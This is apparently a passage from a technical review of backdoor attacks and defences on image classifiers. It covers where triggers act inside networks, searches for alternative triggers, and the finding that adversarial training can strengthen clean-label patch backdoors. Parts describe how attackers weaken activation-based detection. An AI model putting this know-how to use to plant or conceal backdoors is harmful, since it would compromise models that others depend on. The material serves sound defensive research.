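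Repeating the steering in each layer shows at which layer information about the trigger reaches the summary token. The effect typically rises sharply over two or three layers. This rise comes earlier for the faint triggers WaNet, SSBA and BPP than for fixed, visible ones such as BadNets and TrojanNN patches or a blended picture. For SSBA, it begins around layer 5 or 6 of 12 on all three datasets. In two other kinds of transformer trained on Tiny ImageNet, steering the summary activations worked from roughly the middle layers for WaNet, but only in the last few for BadNets.

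Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that a faint trigger makes small changes that the network can detect separately in each patch. To recognise a fixed pattern, the network has to detect particular features in particular places and then combine the results.

The order is different when the intervention covers all tokens. The average shift for a fixed trigger is then effective from the earliest layers, because it includes the pattern at its original position. WaNet's warp changes each image differently, and its average shift becomes effective only a few layers in. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026), which proposes a defence that subtracts an estimated trigger direction while the model is running, also suggests that simple patterns may cause a consistent shift in early layers, and more structured triggers only in deeper ones.

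The weights show a similar difference between triggers. For each class, Karayalçin and colleagues compared the vector that the final layer uses to score the class with the weights of the first few layers. In models with a WaNet or BPP backdoor, the early layers' weights had an unusually large component along the target class's vector. SSBA was a borderline case, and the method failed for patch triggers such as TrojanNN. The test uses neither images nor the trigger, so it gives independent evidence that some faint triggers create a path from the early layers to the target class's score.

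### A fixed pattern of activations

An earlier account describes where triggered images end up instead of how far they move. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, propose that triggered images share a fixed pattern in some of the network's activations:

H = { a : m·a = m·t }

Here a is the list of activations, m is 1 for the neurons involved in the backdoor and 0 for the rest, and t holds those neurons' values. The paper calls this set a hyperplane. It has the same form as the flat set of images that share a patch, with activations in place of pixels.

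A trigger that produces a fixed activation pattern can still shift different images by different amounts. If a trigger sets a neuron to 5, images whose clean values are 0.1 and 0.3 shift by 4.9 and 4.7. These shifts are nearly equal because the neuron is almost inactive on both clean images. If the clean values were 0 and 4, the shifts would be 5 and 1, and the average shift of 3 would describe neither image well.

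To look for the pattern, the researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with six kinds of backdoor, including BadNets, WaNet and Input-Aware. They identified the 3% of neurons in the last convolutional layer that mattered most to the backdoor, and plotted the length of the vector formed by their activations. This length was similar for most triggered images, but not for clean ones. That is consistent with a fixed pattern but doesn't establish one, because different vectors can have the same length, as (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have length 5.

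Intervening on the neurons gives better evidence. The researchers searched for them using ten clean images per class, without knowing the trigger, and then reversed the sign of those neurons' activations. Across five combinations of dataset and attack, the mean attack success rate fell from 96.76% to 0.26%, while clean accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points. The attacks were WaNet, Input-Aware and an image filter, none of which adds a fixed pattern of pixels.

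Their detector searches for such neurons together with a way of altering images that activates them. It flagged 19 of 20 Input-Aware models and one of 20 clean models. Image-specific backdoors, which Neural Cleanse missed in *BAN*, may therefore still rely on a pattern of activations that all triggered images share.

An attacker can weaken this pattern. When Wang, Mei and colleagues added a training term that mixed the backdoor's features with ordinary ones, the detector's accuracy fell from 98% to 65%. But the term also lowered the model's clean accuracy from 94.34% to 87.36% and the ASR from 99.98% to 93.67%.

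### Searching for alternative triggers

If many pixel patterns cause the same internal shift, a defence that teaches the model to ignore the original trigger may leave the others working. To look for them, *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* uses a targeted attack that maximises

J(x) = −L( f(x), t ) + β·( φ(x) · d )

The first term rewards a prediction of the target class t, as in ordinary targeted projected gradient descent (PGD). The second, weighted by β, rewards activations that lie far along the backdoor direction. The main experiments used 200 steps, β = 1 and an L-infinity budget of 32/255, which lets each pixel change by up to about 0.125.

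This objective doesn't require the result to differ from the original trigger. The budget is too small to reproduce a white BadNets patch, but it may allow some of WaNet's fainter changes. The paper calls its alternative triggers "perceptually distinct" from the originals, but its similarity scores are between altered and clean images, not between the two kinds of trigger.

The guided attack reached the target class on most images in every ResNet-18 model, but ordinary targeted PGD did so at least as often with the same budget.

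| Dataset | Attack | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Input-Aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | targeted PGD | 99.89% | 99.67% | 100% | 93.63% |
| CIFAR-10 | guided | 99.78% | 99.53% | 100% | 92.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | targeted PGD | 98.37% | 95.48% | 99.17% | 82.09% |
| CIFAR-100 | guided | 96.32% | 94.19% | 98.66% | 79.96% |
| Tiny ImageNet | targeted PGD | 93.20% | 98.08% | 96.36% | 68.80% |
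| Tiny ImageNet | guided | 89.48% | 97.52% | 96.30% | 63.44% |

The guidance therefore doesn't make the attack more successful. It is meant to make the attack use the backdoor, and the guided perturbations did align with d more closely than those from ordinary PGD. But the objective directly rewards this alignment, so the closer match shows only that the optimisation worked.

### After the original trigger stops working

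The researchers then repaired backdoored CIFAR-10 models with two methods. The method from *BAN* fine-tunes the model while adding adversarial noise to its neurons. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) fine-tunes it to match a clean model's internal attention maps. The table gives the ASR of the original trigger and the success rate of new alternative triggers on the repaired models.

| Trigger | Original, after *BAN* | Alternative, after *BAN* | Original, after NAD | Alternative, after NAD |
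|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| Blended | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| WaNet | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| Input-Aware | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* says in its introduction that alternative triggers still succeed more than 90% of the time after such defences, but these figures range from 63% to 87%. The paper also doesn't state which perturbation budget they used. The main text uses 32/255 and the appendix gives 8/255 as the default, so it is unclear how much the repairs reduced the attack's success.

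A third repair, unlearning, fine-tunes the model on images that contain the original trigger but have their correct labels. It reduced that trigger's attack success rate to near chance, except for the Input-Aware attack. Alternative triggers computed before the repair often still worked, and new ones computed on the repaired model were also highly successful.

Unlearning the alternative triggers had little effect. After the BadNets model on CIFAR-10 had trained on the perturbed images with correct labels, perturbations with a budget of 8/255 still succeeded on 97.70% of images, and newly computed ones succeeded on 97.24%. The researchers conclude that a wider backdoor region remains after each repair.

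However, this experiment doesn't test the original trigger after the repair. Ordinary adversarial vulnerability could also explain the result, because brief fine-tuning on a set of perturbed images doesn't necessarily protect a model against new attacks.

### The missing comparison with clean models

The paper's main inference is that these perturbations succeed because the model has a backdoor. If so, the same attack should work less well on a model without one. The original triggers had success rates close to chance on clean models, which shows that they need a backdoor but not that the alternative triggers do. The paper and its appendices report no targeted attacks on clean models, and no attacks on backdoored models aimed at a class other than the backdoor's target.

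Both comparisons matter because the attack budget is 32/255, four times the 8/255 that the paper uses for its untargeted attacks. At that budget, a targeted attack may well reach most classes in an undefended clean model, although the paper doesn't measure this. Targeted attacks also worked on Shan and colleagues' models without trapdoors. If the attack also reached class 0 on 99% of images in a clean CIFAR-10 model, we could learn almost nothing about the backdoor from the 99.78% for BadNets. The success rates on repaired models have the same problem, since a model would still have ordinary adversarial weaknesses after a repair that removed the backdoor completely.

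The guidance term can't replace these comparisons. According to the paper, targeted PGD might get a cat classified as a dog by using ordinary dog features instead of the backdoor, but following d rules this out. However, d may itself contain features of the target class, as the loss of recall in the vision transformers suggests. An attack could then move along d by making an image look more like an ordinary member of that class to the network. Measuring how far real images of the target class lie along d would show how serious this problem is. The paper's definitions don't separate attacks that use the backdoor from attacks that use ordinary features either. The paper first defines the backdoor region as part of the set of activations that the model assigns to the target class, but later as the whole set. Under the later definition, every successful targeted attack enters the backdoor region,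 whatever features it uses.

Results at smaller budgets are more informative, because at 32/255 targeted PGD on Tiny ImageNet reached the target class on between 93% and 99% of images for all three backdoors. At 8/255, the rates were 34.49% for BadNets, 50.56% for WaNet and 91.50% for the blended trigger. The target was always class 0, so this gap suggests that the type of backdoor affects how easy the class is to reach. A rate near 34% on a clean model would be good evidence that the blended backdoor had opened a shortcut. A rate near 91% would instead suggest that the other two backdoors, or chance differences in training, had made the class harder to reach.

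Even with these controls, the experiments would not show that alternative triggers include universal adversarial perturbations (UAPs). The attack computes a new perturbation for each image, and the researchers leave universal ones to future work. They write that a single perturbation effective across images and models would be the strongest evidence of a stable backdoor region. Different pixel changes can shift two images in the same direction inside the network, so a shared backdoor direction doesn't guarantee a shared perturbation. Trigger inversion, however, does find universal patterns that differ from the planted trigger. Comparing the shift these patterns cause with d would test whether they use the same internal route as the original trigger.

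## What adversarial training does to the shortcut

Adversarial training is the usual way to make a classifier keep its prediction when someone perturbs an image slightly. It should also remove the shortcut that a trigger creates if the trigger is just another small perturbation. In some experiments, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to almost zero, but in others it rose, in one case from 64% to nearly 100%.

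### Training on the worst perturbation

Ordinary training minimises the loss on the training images as they are. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst version of each image that a set of allowed changes can produce:

min_θ Σᵢ max_{x′ ∈ B(xᵢ)} L( f_θ(x′), yᵢ )

θ is the network's parameters, yᵢ is the label of training image xᵢ, and B(xᵢ) is the set of allowed versions of that image. With an L-infinity budget of ε, B(xᵢ) contains every image whose pixels each differ from those of xᵢ by at most ε. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a deep network, so each training step approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD) and then updates θ to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

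If a model classifies an image correctly everywhere in B(x), no perturbation within the budget, universal or not, can make it misclassify that image. The share of such images therefore limits how often a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) of that size can succeed. Weng, Lee and Wu, in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020), trained a backdoored CIFAR-10 network that still classified 48.9% of test images correctly under PGD with a budget of 8/255. Unless PGD missed perturbations that would fool the network on some of these images, a UAP within that budget can make it misclassify at most 51.1% of the test images.

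Yet a 3-by-3-pixel trigger sent 99.9% of triggered images to the target class in the same network. Both results can hold because a patch can change its few pixels by much more than 8/255. Adversarial training can therefore make a class hard to reach in the norm used for training but leave it easy to reach in L0.

### Models that learn the trigger more readily

Weng and colleagues added their trigger only to images from the target class and left the labels correct. A network can classify such images without using the trigger, so this kind of poisoning often plants only a weak backdoor. They trained two networks of the same architecture on the poisoned data, one normally and one adversarially. The adversarial training used a perturbation budget of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the other datasets.

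| Dataset | Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

Adversarial training also raised the ASR in Weng and colleagues' variations on this experiment. On CIFAR-10, the ASR rose from 31.1% to 69.8% for a single-pixel trigger and from 31.4% to 95.1% for a patch placed in a random corner. With a fifth as many poisoned images, the ASR was 15.2% after ordinary training and 88.9% after adversarial training. It also rose with L2 budgets, with a faster one-step attack in place of PGD, and with networks that had twice as many filters per layer. *Exposing Backdoors in Robust Machine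 Learning Models* (2020) also found that attackers can backdoor robust models, with an average ASR of 96% on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Weng and colleagues base their explanation on which features each kind of training can use. Ordinary images contain many features that predict the class well but can be reversed by a small perturbation. Ordinary training relies on these features, which adversarial training has to give up. A patch that appears only on images of the target class, and that a small perturbation can't erase, is then one of the more reliable features left.

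Their direct evidence for this is thin. They show saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a prediction, for one clean and one poisoned ImageNet image. In these maps, the adversarially trained network responded more to features a person would recognise. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, objected that the analysis of the cause rested on a single example. The meta-reviewer preferred a narrower claim, that robust models rely on different features and therefore pick up triggers consistent with the class more readily.

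Two of the paper's results complicate the idea of a trade-off between adversarial and backdoor robustness. In the first, adding layers that filter noise out of the network's activations raised the ASR on CIFAR-10 from 64.1% to 99.6% under ordinary training, although accuracy under PGD stayed at 0%. Something other than adversarial robustness can therefore strengthen the backdoor. In the second result, adversarial training raised the ASR from 33.5% to 72.4% for a trigger that sets the blue channel to zero in a small region, which Weng and colleagues regard as a fragile feature. The trigger may be less fragile than they suggest, because lowering a blue value of 0.8 to zero is a change about 25 times the budget.

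The effect of adversarial training also depends on how the images are poisoned. When Weng and colleagues mislabelled the poisoned images instead, ordinary training already gave an ASR of 100% on CIFAR-10 and 98.1% on ImageNet, leaving almost no room for an increase. Their main results show that adversarial training makes a weak attack stronger, but provide little evidence about attacks that already work.

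### A trigger inside the budget

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, got the opposite result on MNIST. They added an X to the top left corner of images from the other classes and labelled those images as the target class. They designed this trigger to fit within their adversarial training budget of 0.3, so it changed no pixel by more than that.

The table gives their results for target digit 0. The robust training loss is the estimated share of training images that the adversarially trained network gets wrong under PGD. The last column gives the calculated loss if the network ignored the trigger, was marked wrong on every mislabelled image, and failed on 9% of the rest, as it did without poisoning.

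| Poisoning rate | ASR, ordinary training | ASR, adversarial training | Robust training loss | Loss if the network ignores the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 15% | 100% | 1% | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 30% | 100% | 5% | 0.41 | 0.36 |

The highest attack success rate after adversarial training was 6% across all ten target digits. The last two columns agree closely up to a poisoning rate of 20%, so the loss seems to rise simply because the network does not fit the poisoned images.

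Suppose the training set contains an image of a 3 and a copy of it with the trigger, labelled 0. Each image lies within the other's perturbation budget, so no classifier can keep both assigned labels under every allowed perturbation. Because clean images outnumber poisoned ones, adversarial training favours the label 3 for both.

Manoj and Blum prove a version of this for linear classifiers. If some classifier keeps all clean images at least a distance γ from the decision boundary, and the trigger moves an image by at most γ, then with enough poisoned data no classifier can keep every training image at least γ from the boundary on the side that matches its label. An image and its mislabelled copy would have to be at least 2γ apart, but the trigger moves the image by at most γ.

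A high robust loss can therefore be a sign of poisoned data. In a more general theorem, the trainer either gets a low robust loss, in which case no allowed trigger works, or rejects the data. The theorem assumes that the trainer knows the set of possible triggers and can minimise the robust loss exactly. It also requires a limit on the complexity of the model class, so that results on the training set carry over to new images. Manoj and Blum chose MNIST partly because a network can become robust on it. Poisoning would be harder to detect this way on CIFAR-10, where Weng and colleagues' network got about half the test images wrong under PGD, because a small increase in an already high loss would be difficult to notice.

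The same paper gives a condition for a backdoor to be possible. It defines a type of model's "memorization capacity" as the number of separate sets of inputs outside the clean data that the model can label in any way while still classifying the clean data correctly. In the paper's two-class setting, a successful attack exists exactly when this capacity is at least 1 for the sets of triggered images an attacker could produce. If the clean data occupy s of d dimensions and the trigger may add any vector, a linear classifier has a capacity of at least d − s. In the earlier linear example, clean images vary only in x₁, so d − s = 2 − 1 = 1, and the trigger pixel is the spare dimension. Adversarial training removes some of the freedom to label inputs outside the clean data, because it fixes the label of every input within the perturbation budget of a clean image.

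### Matching the perturbation to the trigger

In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) varied both the kind of perturbation and the budget. They trained ResNet-18 networks against L-infinity and L2 perturbations, spatial perturbations, which move pixels, and perceptual perturbations, which limit the change in a network's internal activations. The table shows the kind of perturbation that best matched each of two CIFAR-10 triggers, along with random perturbations that reduced accuracy by about as much.

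| Trigger | Training | Accuracy on clean images | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 checkerboard | ordinary | 94.82% | 100% |
| 3 by 3 checkerboard | adversarial, spatial | 84.21% | 3.03% |
| 3 by 3 checkerboard | random, spatial | 83.68% | 44.98% |
| Blended cartoon | ordinary | 94.50% | 98.47% |
| Blended cartoon | adversarial, L-infinity 4/255 | 87.17% | 4.56% |
| Blended cartoon | random noise | 86.92% | 56.86% |

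Swapping the two kinds of adversarial training gave much worse results. Training with spatial perturbations lowered the blended trigger's ASR only to about 80%. With L-infinity perturbations, the checkerboard's ASR rose with the perturbation budget, as in Weng and colleagues' experiments, and reached 100% at 12/255. At 16/255 it fell to almost zero, but accuracy on clean images was only about 70%. Every kind of perturbation removed WaNet's warp.

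Gao and colleagues think that spatial perturbations work on patches because they distort the pattern. The comparison with random perturbations suggests that the choice of distortion also matters. On a poisoned image labelled as the target class, the perturbation that raises the loss most damages whatever the network uses to recognise that class. If the network relies on the trigger, searching for this perturbation produces one that damages the trigger. A random distortion of similar size often leaves the trigger recognisable.

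Since a defender doesn't know which trigger to expect, Gao and colleagues combined spatial and L-infinity perturbations. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR fell from 97.24% to 2.44%, and accuracy fell from 94.41% to 81.60%. On CIFAR-100, the ASR averaged 5.46%, but one blended trigger reached 22.88%. Accuracy there dropped by about 20 points. In the journal version, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2023) report that the combination no longer removed patch backdoors completely at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%.

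### Trigger size against training budget

Whether the trigger fits within the training budget explains much of the conflict. Manoj and Blum's X fit within it, and the shortcut disappeared. Weng and colleagues don't state how much their patches change each pixel, but an opaque patch normally far exceeds a budget of 8/255, so the model can still use it as a feature.

Manoj and Blum mislabelled their poisoned images and Weng and colleagues did not, which might instead explain why their results differ. Gao and colleagues partly tested this explanation. When they tested the components of their combined method, L-infinity training alone failed to remove a patch backdoor planted with wrong labels, so mislabelling is not enough to make adversarial training work.

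However, the boundary between the two outcomes isn't sharp. Blending at a strength of α = 0.15 can change a pixel by up to 38/255, but adversarial training with a budget of only 8/255 almost removed that trigger in the 2023 experiments. The earlier linear example suggests how a budget smaller than the trigger can be enough. The score is again x₁ − w·x₂. The source images have a class feature x₁ between 2 and 6, and the trigger raises x₂ from 0 to 1. An L-infinity attack lowers x₁ by ε and raises x₂ by ε. To protect an image with x₁ = 2, the model needs 2 − ε − w·ε > 0, so w must stay below 2/ε − 1.

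| Training budget ε | Upper limit on w | Source images that the trigger can still flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19 | all |
| 0.25 | 7 | all |
| 0.4 | 4 | those with a class feature below 4 |
| 0.7 | 1.9 | none |
| 1 | 1 | none |

Robustness within the budget limits how steeply the score can fall as the trigger gets stronger. In a linear model the slope is constant, so the same limit applies up to the trigger's full strength, and the backdoor weakens well before the budget reaches the trigger's size. A deep network is less constrained because it could respond weakly to a faint trigger and strongly to the full one.

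The average change per pixel may also matter more than the largest change. If image and pattern values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, blending at 0.15 changes a pixel by 0.05 on average. In a linear model that gave every trigger pixel equal weight, a perturbation of 8/255 (about 0.031) would have 63% of that trigger's effect. A black-and-white checkerboard patch changes its pixels by about 0.5 on average, so the same perturbation would have 6% of its effect. This fits the finding that L-infinity training removes blended triggers at budgets that leave patches intact.

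Experiments support some parts of this account better than others. Gao and colleagues varied both the strength of a blended trigger and the training budget, and the backdoor survived larger budgets at the highest strength than at lower ones. None of the three groups varied both for a patch, for instance by fading one on CIFAR-10 until it fit within the budget. It is well established that adversarial training can raise the ASR of an opaque patch, but the evidence that it does so by removing competing features is still mainly the saliency maps.

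The one remaining direct conflict is on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 16/255, where Weng and colleagues found an ASR of 100% and Gao and colleagues found almost 0%. Both used 3 by 3 patches on correctly labelled images, and the patches presumably far exceeded the budget. The poisoning rates, reported as 5% and 0.5%, may be the same. Weng and colleagues' 5% can't be a share of the whole ImageNet training set, because an ImageNet class contains only about 0.1% of the training images. If it is a share of the target class, it comes to 0.5% of all images on CIFAR-10. The networks differed (a ResNet-32 and a ResNet-18), and neither group tested whether that explains the gap.

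### Searching for triggers in robust models

Adversarial training may also make a surviving trigger easier to recover. Weng and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to recover a trigger pattern from models backdoored with a complex watermark, then fine-tuned the models on images carrying that pattern with random labels, to teach them to ignore it. On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate from 99.7% to 39.3% for ordinarily trained models, and from 92.7% to 1.2% for adversarially trained ones. The pattern recovered from an adversarially trained ImageNet model also looked more like the real watermark.

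A robust model has fewer unrelated small patterns that fool it, so the search may have fewer wrong solutions to find. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the ordinary models were trained on mislabelled images and the robust ones on correctly labelled images. The paper also doesn't report the norms of the recovered patterns, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training changes how much the target class stands out from the others.

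Tao and colleagues argue that robustness to ordinary adversarial attacks also does little to remove natural backdoors, because their triggers can be plainly visible. For example, the natural patch in the VGG16 network can change each pixel it covers by up to the full range of values, so adversarial training with changes of at most 8/255 per pixel does not guarantee protection against it.
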